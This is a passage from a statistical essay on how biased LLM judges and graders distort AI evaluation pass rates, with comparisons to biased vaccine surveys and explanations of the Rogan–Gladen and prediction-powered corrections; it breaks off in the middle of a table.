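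Real judges seem to show a mixture. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose between the same pairs of responses 50 times. The instability was concentrated in a few questions. On average about 14% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the 29 questions produced no disagreement at all. Yagubyan recommends multiple trials and calculates that the majority verdict from 11 trials matches the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Repeating trials this way identifies the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong. The study is also small, used older models, and deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so it probably overstates how often judges change their verdicts on ordinary work.

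Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, compared majorities with human labels. Three open-weight models marked summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with the source article, three times each. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
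| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so voting raised Qwen 3's slope only from 0.59 to 0.61. Turning off sampling, the equivalent of temperature zero, didn't help at all, because it removed the disagreement between runs but left the errors in place.

Statisticians can describe the mixture with an error correlation, which is 0 if the judge errs independently on every repeat and 1 if its verdict on an answer never changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated this correlation on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A model that assumed independent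 votes mispredicted jury accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a model that gave each item its own probability of a correct verdict.

### Votes from different judges

A panel of different models ought to do better than a single judge, because the models need not share the same fixed mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Language models are not very independent, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items. Each judge classified the logical relation between two sentences, and the majority label from 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

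Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member managed 71.8% alone. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, this gives about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited panel of such judges would be worth only 1/φ, or 2.6. Some of the shared errors may be honest disagreement with a debatable label, since people were also divided on many of these items. But Kohli grouped the items by human disagreement to account for this, and found that it explained at most 13.5% of the shortfall on this dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a ten-judge panel is worth 3.5 independent votes, even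 when all ten agree.

Panels can still reduce bias when their members are biased in different directions. In tests on sentiment and toxicity ratings, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had lower average bias than single judges, and that varying the prompt and rating scale within the panel lowered it further. Panels that could include the same model more than once did worse.

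If every grader on a panel is biased in the same direction, a majority vote keeps that bias. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that language models accept answers as correct too often, and that a majority vote among them helped but wasn't enough. A minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to fail an answer, worked better. A veto lowers the rate of wrong passes but raises the rate of wrong fails, so it changes both the size of the bias and the true pass rate at which the bias changes sign.

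### Repeatable verdicts can still be biased

A team that checks only whether its judge repeats its own verdicts may choose a biased judge. In *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes evaluated 21 judge models from nine providers, using about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. They measured test–retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same items again. They also measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and recording how far one position's share of wins was from one half.

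Sixteen judges took both tests. Two of them combined a reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10:

| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the largest position bias. Its bias of 0.192 means that answers in one position won about 69% of the time, although every answer appeared in both positions. Norman and colleagues call this a "consistency–bias paradox", but by their own explanation it is hardly paradoxical, because a judge that always chose the answer shown first would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible.

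The result doesn't mean that reliable judges are usually biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of only 0.004, and the other 14 judges with both measurements did not meet the two criteria together. High reliability was also expected because all the runs used temperature 0. Position bias arises when a judge compares two answers, not when it marks one answer pass or fail. A simple fix for comparisons is to run both orders and average the results, since repeating the same order leaves the bias unchanged.

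Newer judge models still show bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests that altered features such as an answer's position or tone, and counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number expected by chance. This excess was 9.7 verdicts in 100 for the median judge from 2026, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Pass-or-fail graders have consistent biases too. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists studies suggesting that model graders favor longer outputs, particular styles and answers from their own model family. Grading the same answer again doesn't remove these influences, because its length, style and source haven't changed.

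### Errors fixed to a task

A unit test usually gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same program. If that verdict is wrong, the test may also be wrong about every new program the system writes for that task. The CORE-Bench grader that expected "96.124991…" would have marked down "96.12" in every trial, however many were run.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks and the system has a 0.45 chance of truly passing each. If the tests for two tasks are broken and reject everything, the system can get credit only on the other 18, and the grader pass rate is 18/20 × 0.45 = 0.405. If the two broken tests accept everything instead, the rate is 0.405 + 2/20 = 0.505, just above the threshold. Increasing the number of trials per task from ten to ten thousand doesn't change these expected values. The broken tests can also make the result look more precise, because ten identical verdicts on a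 task look like consistent performance.

The effect of a broken test on the measured pass rate also depends on the task it belongs to. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the two tests that reject everything lower a system's measured pass rate by 0.10 when they belong to tasks it always solves, but have no effect when they belong to tasks it never solves. The same test suite can therefore have a different sensitivity for two systems with the same true pass rate.

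Adding new tasks removes only part of the error from broken tests. If a tenth of the tests in a large pool of tasks reject everything, a random set of 20 tasks contains two broken tests on average, but about 12% of such sets contain none and 13% contain four or more. Drawing more tasks brings the share of broken tests close to one tenth, so if faults are unrelated to difficulty, the measured pass rate approaches 0.9θ instead of θ.

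### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

The example grader's agreement rate of 86.75% left room for a large bias in either direction. Here are three graders that each agree with the reference on 90 of the same 100 trials, 45 of which truly pass:

| Grader | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Agreement | Pass rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.45 | 0 |
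| Strict | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The lenient and strict graders have equal agreement and opposite biases, and their reports on the same work differ by 20 percentage points. The reason is that disagreement is the sum of the two kinds of error, while bias is the difference between them:

1 − agreement = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) + (1 − q1)θ

The bias therefore can't exceed 1 − agreement, but this bound is rarely tight enough to be useful. Agreement would have to exceed 95% to guarantee that bias alone can't move a system's estimated pass rate across a gap of 0.05. Ranking two systems is harder, because the grader might overestimate one pass rate and underestimate the other. If the agreement rate is r for both, their true pass rates must differ by more than 2(1 − r) to guarantee that bias alone can't reverse their order. Since leading models often differ by only a few points, Dorner and colleagues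 conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99%.

They also show that this happens in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key, although only 79% of them were right, and the resulting ranking of ten leading models was badly out of order. With such a key, a stronger model loses credit whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

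Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this. Cohen's κ (kappa) compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the grader and the reference each gave passes and fails at their usual rates, but independently of each other. It is a useful check on high agreement rates. In the 21-judge evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human choices 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, but its κ was only 0.51. In the table above, though, the lenient grader has a κ of 0.80 and the strict one 0.79, so κ barely distinguishes them.

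The agreement rate also depends on the system being graded. The example grader agrees with the truth on 80% of true failures and 95% of true passes, so its overall agreement is 0.80 + 0.15θ, where θ is the system's true pass rate. Agreement rises from 81% when θ is 0.05 to 94% when θ is 0.95. Even a grader that can't tell passes from failures can have a high agreement rate. If θ is 0.05, a grader that passes 5% of answers at random agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and has no bias, but it would also report 0.05 on average for every other system.

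Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement, (q1 + q0)/2, which correctly scores that random grader at 0.5. Balanced agreement determines the slope J, and therefore how strongly the grader compresses differences, but not the direction of the bias. The example grader has a balanced agreement of 0.875, and so does a grader with the two rates swapped (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95). For the system with a true pass rate of 0.45, the example grader reports 0.5375 and the swapped one reports 0.3875.

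## Why more trials shrink only the sampling error

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed pass rate p̂ differs from the grader pass rate p by more than any fixed amount. This bound falls to zero as the number of trials n grows, so p̂ converges to p. The inequality doesn't involve the true pass rate θ, and p̂ converges to θ only if the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out.

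The inequality also bounds how quickly p̂ concentrates around p rather than θ as trials are added. When the bias B is positive, p̂ is closer to θ than to p only if it falls more than B/2 below p, which has probability at most e^(−nB²/2). In the running example, where θ = 0.45, p = 0.5375 and B = 0.0875, this probability is at most 2.2% after 1,000 trials and 0.05% after 2,000.

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average of (p̂ − θ)² over many repetitions of the same evaluation. Since p̂ − θ = (p̂ − p) + B, squaring gives

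(p̂ − θ)² = (p̂ − p)² + 2B(p̂ − p) + B²

The first term averages to the variance of p̂, which is p(1 − p)/n for independent trials with the same chance of a pass. The middle term averages to zero, because B is a constant and p̂ is on average equal to p. The last term doesn't vary. So

mean squared error = p(1 − p)/n + B²

Only the first term contains n. However many trials the team runs, the mean squared error can't fall below B². (If the trials repeat a small set of tasks, the variance stops falling too. New tasks cure that, but they leave B² in place.)

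| Trials n | Typical sampling error | Typical total error | Share of mean squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.112 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 97% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0875 | 100% |

Each typical error is the square root of the corresponding average squared error, which puts it on the same scale as the pass rate. A twentyfold increase in trials, from 50 to 1,000, lowers the typical total error from 0.112 to 0.089.

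### What precision does to the interval and the decision

A team that reports p̂ with the ordinary 95% interval will see the interval narrow as it adds trials. The interval narrows around p, so it contains θ less and less often:

| Trials n | Half-width | Interval contains θ | p̂ above 0.50 | Whole interval above 0.50 | p̂ above 0.50 with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.138 | 76% | 70% | 9% | 24% |
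| 200 | 0.069 | 30% | 86% | 19% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | under 0.1% | 99% | 66% | under 0.1% |

(These figures treat p̂ as following a bell curve. With 50 trials, the exact chances of more than 25 passes are four or five points lower than the table's.)

With 50 trials, the interval is wide enough to include both p and θ in most runs. With 1,000 trials, the half-width is about a third of the bias, so the interval contains θ only if p̂ is at least 0.056 below p, which almost never happens. At both sample sizes, the interval contains p in about 95% of runs.

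More trials make the wrong decision more likely because they pull p̂ toward 0.5375, which is on the wrong side of the 0.50 threshold. In a 50-trial run, p̂ falls at or below the threshold by chance about 30% of the time, and the team makes the right decision. At 1,000 trials, this happens in fewer than one run in a hundred. With a perfect grader, the same extra trials nearly eliminate the wrong decision.

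A more cautious rule, requiring the whole interval to lie above 0.50 before declaring a pass, protects the team only while the sample is too small to settle the question. Under this rule, the team wrongly declares a pass in 9% of runs with 50 trials, 66% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 4,000.

More trials still help when θ and p are on the same side of the threshold. For a system with θ = 0.30, the example grader's long-run rate is 0.425. The bias is larger, at 0.125, but the chance of an observed rate above 0.50 falls from about 14% with 50 trials to 2% with 200. Extra trials make the decision worse only for systems with true pass rates between 0.40 and 0.50. Unfortunately, teams usually run more trials when a result is close to the threshold, as results for these systems often are.

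### How many trials are worth running

One way to judge a sample size is to find the point where the bias becomes as large as the radius. Setting the Hoeffding radius √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) equal to |B| and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2B²)

At 95% confidence, with B = 0.0875, the interval's radius equals the bias at about 241 trials. The interval then contains the true pass rate θ only when p̂ is at or below p, so a nominal 95% interval contains θ about half the time. The normal approximation gives a narrower radius, which equals B at about 125 trials.

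The other yardstick is an effective sample size, the number of perfectly graded trials that would have the same mean squared error. With a perfect grader, m trials have a mean squared error of θ(1 − θ)/m. Setting this equal to the biased grader's error gives

m = θ(1 − θ) / (B² + p(1 − p)/n)

In the running example, 50 trials give an estimate about as accurate as 20 perfectly graded ones would, 200 trials are equivalent to 28, and 1,000 to 31. As n grows, m approaches a limit of θ(1 − θ)/B², which is about 32. Grading 33 trials without error would give a more accurate estimate than a million verdicts from this grader.

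Both quantities depend on the square of the bias:

| Bias (θ = 0.45) | Trials at which the Hoeffding radius equals the bias | Ceiling on effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,444 | 2,475 |
| 0.02 | 4,611 | 619 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 99 |
| 0.0875 | 241 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 184 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 46 | 6 |

Halving the example grader's bias would raise the ceiling from 32 to 129, while extra trials would not raise it at all. If the bias were only 0.01, a team running a few hundred trials would have little reason to worry about its grader.

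The effective sample size depends on the size of the errors but not their direction, so it can make the biased grader look better than it is. The example system would score above 0.50 in fewer than one in four runs of 32 perfectly graded trials, but in 99% of runs of 1,000 trials graded by the biased grader.

### The vaccine surveys

The best-known demonstration of this effect comes from opinion research, where the bias arises from who answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a survey average is exactly the product of three factors:

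error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. The factor ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that person. Random sampling keeps ρ small, around 1/√N. If people with one opinion are less willing to respond, ρ stays at a value set by their reluctance.

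Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters from a survey on the 2016 US presidential election. He calculated that even with a ρ this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400. The usual interval around such an estimate would be "precisely centered at a wrong location".

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with a known answer, the official count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

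| Survey | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points | Too narrow to see on a chart, far from the CDC count |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | 14 points | Missed the CDC count in almost every round |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | 4.2 points | Contained the CDC count in 10 rounds of 11 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its intervals had about the right coverage. Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10. The ceiling formula gives a similar figure for May. Since θ(1 − θ) is at most 0.25, an error of 0.17 limits the effective sample size to 0.25/0.17², or about 8.7, whatever the true uptake was.

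The CDC's count also had errors, such as late reports from the states. But Valerie Bradley noted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that Delphi-Facebook was still between 14 and 20 points too high after allowing for a 5% error in that count. Gelman objected there to the claim that small biases are "compounded" as samples grow, because a smaller Delphi-Facebook survey would have been just as biased. Shiro Kuriwaki agreed, and explained that the bias becomes a larger part of the total error. In the running example, B² likewise stays constant while its share of the mean squared error rises from 61% to 97%.

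Other surveys had the same problem as those two. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against a benchmark for vaccination among adults under 60 and found a statistically significant error in 29 of them. Sampling error alone would have produced a significant error in one or two.

A 2024 election survey shows the ceiling on effective sample size almost directly. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, calculated the effective size for each US state before any weighting by the election result. The actual samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but the effective sizes were all between 12 and 22. Texas had an effective size of 19 from 4,222 respondents, and Wyoming had 17 from 88.

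### What the big survey was for

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), from the team that ran the Facebook survey, thought the comparison was unfair. In *Big data, big problems*, their response to an earlier draft of the vaccine paper, they accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy. But they had built the survey to detect sudden rises in symptoms within individual cities and counties. Detecting those rises takes many responses, and a biased sample still works as long as the bias changes slowly.

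They also argued that the effective sample size depends on the question. They calculated that matching their survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate would have taken a simple random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, when the ranking was close to its least accurate, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Bradley and colleagues replied in the final paper that the survey had overestimated the speed of the vaccine rollout as well as the level of uptake, and that the Facebook team had published estimates of that level.

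Later work partly supports the Facebook team. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the US survey's median error was 12.8 percentage points for the vaccination rate but only 0.7 points for the weekly change. The median effective sample size was 15 for the rate and about 10,000 for the weekly change. The small weekly errors are compatible with the criticism, because errors in the same direction add up. An overestimate of 0.7 points a week becomes almost ten points over the 14 weeks they examined.

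The same defence would work for an evaluation that tracks progress with an unchanged grader. The example grader shrinks every real difference by a quarter, but the team can still tell which of two systems is better if it runs enough trials. But a threshold decision depends on the level of the pass rate, and both sides agreed that the big survey got the level of vaccination wrong.

### How grader error differs from selection bias

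A biased survey samples the wrong mix of people, but it may record each person's answer correctly. If so, the error disappears once the survey has reached everyone. In Meng's formula, the middle factor is zero when n = N.

Even if a team runs every task in a benchmark, so that no selection remains, the grader will still pass some true failures and fail some true passes. Meng says his formula applies only when the recorded values can be trusted, and an imperfect grader violates that condition.

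Reinhart and Tibshirani give an example that separates the two problems. Half of a population is vaccinated, and an interviewer visits a random sample of it. The interviewer is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. There is no selection bias, but the survey overestimates uptake by 50 points. In an evaluation, the interviewer would be a grader with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

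The vaccine surveys may have had both unrepresentative samples and false answers. Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, which includes any false answers. The two big surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that this wording made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer honestly, though nobody tested the two wordings on the same population. An evaluation can likewise have both unrepresentative tasks and a biased grader. The two biases then add up or partly cancel, and running more trials of the same kind removes neither.

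### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias

Bradley and colleagues could measure the surveys' errors because the CDC had counted vaccinations separately. In their review of such surveys, *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) note that analysts can't determine ρ from the sample without further data or assumptions.

Grader verdicts have the same limitation. Suppose a team runs so many trials that it knows p = 0.5375 exactly, but knows nothing about the grader. Every row of this table fits its data perfectly:

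| True pass rate θ | Sensitivity q1 | Specificity q0 | Grader pass rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.4625 | 0.5375 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.617 | 0.5375 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.5375 |
| 0.5375 | 1 | 1 | 0.5375 |
| 0.80 | 0.672 | 1 | 0.5375 |
| 1 | 0.5375 | Any | 0.5375 |

It might seem that a panel of graders would solve this, because their disagreements expose some of their mistakes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that it doesn't. They consider any number of language models, each judging the same item under any number of prompts. Let u stand for the full pattern of verdicts on one trial, such as "the first two graders passed it and the third failed it". Let f₁(u) be the probability of that pattern when the trial truly passes, and f₀(u) its probability when the trial truly fails. The team can observe only how often each pattern occurs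 overall:

P(u) = θf₁(u) + (1 − θ)f₀(u)

To prove this, suppose that f₁ and f₀ both equal the observed distribution P. Then for any θ from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is θP(u) + (1 − θ)P(u) = P(u), so every value of θ fits the data perfectly. Unlimited trials would give the team the exact frequency of every pattern, but θ could still be anything from 0 to 1.

The ambiguity can arise even without the proof's extreme assumption that graders' verdicts are unrelated to the truth, which few teams would believe of their own graders. Suppose three graders give identical verdicts on every trial and pass 53.75% of them. Those same verdicts could come from three perfect graders and a system with θ = 0.5375, or from three graders that all make the example grader's mistakes on the same trials and a system with θ = 0.45.

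We could remove much of the ambiguity by assuming that the graders err independently, given each trial's true result. Statisticians have used this assumption since Dawid and Skene's work in 1979 to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. Chen and colleagues reject it for language models, which share training data and are often trained on one another's outputs. The evidence on judge panels supports them. In Kohli's test, nine judges made so many of the same mistakes that their votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

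A weaker assumption is that true passes get pass verdicts at least as often as true failures do. It doesn't narrow the range at all, because it allows the two rates to be equal. Requiring a strictly higher rate would hardly help, since the difference could be arbitrarily small. The team needs some information from outside the verdicts about how large the difference is. Knowing a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity, for example, does limit θ. Chen and colleagues present the impossibility result as a known fact about mixtures of distributions that people who use language models as graders need to respect.

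### What this means for confidence intervals

Chen and colleagues also use this result to prove a limit on confidence intervals. If a procedure's intervals are to contain θ at least 95% of the time, whatever the graders' errors are like, their average length must be at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least 90% of the time, the interval must cover the entire scale.

Suppose the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and have the same distribution whatever the true pass rate t is. The procedure uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same distribution of intervals for every t. But its intervals must contain t at least 95% of the time, whatever t is. They must therefore contain 0.1 at least 95% of the time, and likewise 0.2 and every other possible value.

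The average length of an interval is the integral, over all values of t, of the chance that the interval contains t. If that chance is at least 0.95 everywhere between 0 and 1, the average length is at least 0.95. The interval can also miss 0 at most 5% of the time and 1 at most 5% of the time, so at least 90% of the time it contains both and therefore covers the whole range.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of trials, so the interval can be no narrower with a million verdicts than with ten. Any narrow interval for θ depends on an assumption about the grader. The ordinary interval around p̂ assumes that B = 0.

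## Checking a sample of verdicts and correcting the estimate

A team can estimate how often its grader errs by having a trusted reference, usually a human expert, mark some of the same trials. Suppose this yields m1 true passes and m0 true failures. The fraction of the true passes that the grader marked as passes, q̂1, estimates its sensitivity, and the fraction of the true failures that it marked as failures, q̂0, estimates its specificity.

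These two estimates are enough to undo the bias. The grader pass rate is p = (1 − q0) + Jθ, so subtracting 1 − q0 and dividing by J gives back θ. With estimates in place of the unknown quantities, the formula is

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1)/(q̂0 + q̂1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where θ is the share of people who have the disease and p is the share who test positive. In the running example, it turns the grader's long-run rate of 0.5375 into (0.5375 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.45, the true value.

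A real run won't give exactly 0.5375, though. The three teams that observed 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45 in 100 trials would correct their results to 0.51, 0.40 and 0.33, even if they knew the grader's error rates exactly. The correction removes the 0.0875 of grader bias from all three results, but it also divides their sampling errors by J, which makes them a third larger. The team that observed 0.45 had matched the true pass rate by luck, and the correction moves its estimate away to 0.33.

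### A second sampling error

In practice the teams don't know the error rates exactly, because q̂1 and q̂0 come from finite samples. A small error in p̂ moves θ̂ by 1/J times as much. A small error in q̂0 moves it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and a small error in q̂1 moves it by θ/J times as much in the opposite direction. If the checked trials are separate from the n trials behind p̂, the three errors are independent and their variances add:

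variance of θ̂ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Only the first term contains n. The second shrinks as the team checks more true failures, and the third as it checks more true passes. So the correction replaces a fixed bias with a second sampling error, which the team can reduce as far as it likes, but only by checking more verdicts.

Here are the three terms for the running example, with 200 trials, 50 checked true failures and 50 checked true passes:

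| Source of error | Term before dividing by J² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trials | 0.00124 | 52% |
| 50 checked true failures | 0.00097 | 40% |
| 50 checked true passes | 0.00019 | 8% |

The sum is 0.00240. Dividing by J² = 0.5625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.065, so the 95% interval has a half-width of 0.128. With unlimited trials the first term disappears and the half-width falls to 0.089, where it stays until the team checks more verdicts.

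The obvious alternative is to have the expert mark 100 randomly chosen trials and not use the grader at all. That gives a half-width of 0.098. With 50 checks of each kind, the grader has to mark about 1,000 trials before the corrected estimate does as well:

| Checked verdicts | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | Unlimited n | Same number of expert-marked trials, no grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | 0.128 | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
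| 200 + 200 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 |

This is little benefit from a grader that is right almost 87% of the time. Correcting the estimate is still better than reporting the raw rate with 200 trials and 50 checks of each kind, because it lowers the chance of an estimate above the 0.50 threshold from 86% to about 22%. But at n = 200 the raw rate has a typical total error of 0.094, and the corrected rate has a larger one if the team checks fewer than about 16 verdicts of each kind. A team with so few checks would do better to report the raw rate.

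The corrected estimate is also still slightly biased, because the formula divides by an estimate of J and the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. In the running example, with 50 checks of each kind, the remaining bias is about −0.002, which is negligible compared with the original 0.0875.

The factors (1 − θ)² and θ² determine which error rate matters more. At θ = 0.05, an error in specificity moves the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in sensitivity, so a claim about a rare behavior depends almost entirely on specificity.

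This assumes the checked verdicts are independent. If 50 checks come from five tasks, and the unit tests for a task tend to make the same mistake every time, the team learns about only five test suites, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Lee and colleagues' interval

Lee and colleagues proposed this correction for language-model judges in November 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026. Their interval uses the variance above, adjusted slightly to work better with small samples. For a 95% interval, the method adds about two passes and two fails to the observed trials, and one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of checks. It also shifts the center slightly and limits the interval to between 0 and 1.

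They tested the correction on simulated data from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They ran 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates, each with 1,000 trials and 200 checked verdicts, split equally. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates. The ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few pass rates.

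For real data, Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and treated the human votes as the truth. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the pairs and corrected its verdicts on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits for each of six models. Coverage was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals averaged 0.18 to 0.27 in length, too wide to tell whether a system within five points of a threshold is above or below it.

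The paper also gives an example that makes the correction seem to need fewer checks than it usually does. For the same judge, an unlimited number of trials and an observed rate of 0.3, the paper reports that about 200 checked verdicts give an interval shorter than 0.1. This judge would produce an observed rate of 0.3 for a system that never succeeds, so the corrected estimate is zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With 100 checks of each kind, the formula gives an interval from −0.18 to 0.13, which becomes 0 to 0.13 after the cut. Getting the interval under 0.1 takes about 180 checks of each kind.

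At an observed rate of 0.5, the corrected estimate is one third. The same 200 checks give an interval 0.21 long, which lies entirely between 0 and 1, so none of it is cut off. Shortening the interval to less than 0.1 takes about 445 checks of each kind, or 890 in all. An expert marking random trials without a judge would need about 340 trials to reach the same length.

### Where the correction fails

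Dividing by J makes the corrected rate unreliable when the grader is weak or the checks are few. If J is 0.2, the formula multiplies every error in the numerator by five, and the estimate of J is so uncertain that it may come out near zero or negative. The corrected rate can then fall outside 0 to 1.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected for errors by a judge that checked whether recommended products exist in a catalog. On one catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

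The problem is even worse when the grader reports no defects at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported none and human reviewers confirmed 23. If a reported defect counts as a "pass" in the formula, then p̂ = 0 and the numerator is q̂0 − 1, which can't be positive. The correction therefore returns zero or less, however poor the judge's sensitivity is. In that case, only independent human review can bound the true rate.

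Even 100 checks may be too few when the pass rate is low. Suppose a grader correctly fails 97 of 100 checked true failures. That result is compatible with a specificity anywhere from 0.92 to 0.99, so the grader could wrongly pass anywhere from 1% to 8% of true failures. For a pass rate near a threshold of 1 in 20, that uncertainty alone could change the decision.

Comparisons between corrected rates are also less certain, because the uncertainty in each rate carries over to the difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a 288-row audit to correct the rates in two arms of an experiment separately. The interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197, with a 0.685 probability that the difference was positive. The paper concludes that this result can't support a headline claim.

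### Starting from the checked sample instead

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the checked trials only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the team picked those trials at random from the system's own attempts, the share of true passes among them is also an unbiased estimate of θ, which the formula doesn't use. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this information as well.

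Let ȳ be the share of true passes among m randomly chosen checked trials, and p̂c the share of the same trials that the grader passed. The difference p̂c − ȳ estimates the grader bias, and PPI subtracts it from the grader's pass rate on the n unchecked trials:

θ̂ = p̂ − (p̂c − ȳ)

Rearranged, this is ȳ + (p̂ − p̂c), the checked sample's true pass rate plus an adjustment. Suppose a team checks 100 trials of the example system and finds 48 true passes, while the grader passed 56 of them. Across thousands of unchecked trials, the grader passes 53.75%. The checked sample evidently contained slightly more passes than a typical sample would, so PPI lowers the estimate from 0.48 to 0.4575.

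The full adjustment is often too large, since much of the difference between p̂ and p̂c may be noise in the grader's verdicts. A refinement called PPI++ scales it by a factor λ:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂c)

Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The value with the smallest variance is

λ* = Jθ(1 − θ) / [(1 + m/n) p(1 − p)]

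In the running example with unlimited trials, λ* is 0.747, and the team's estimate becomes 0.463. (The team has to estimate λ* from its data, which costs some accuracy when checks are few.)

This formula has J in the numerator, which is why PPI++ copes so much better with bad graders. As J falls, λ* falls with it and the estimate moves back toward the expert's marks. Here are the 95% half-widths at θ = 0.45 with 100 random checks, unlimited trials and graders that err equally often on true passes and true failures:

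| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
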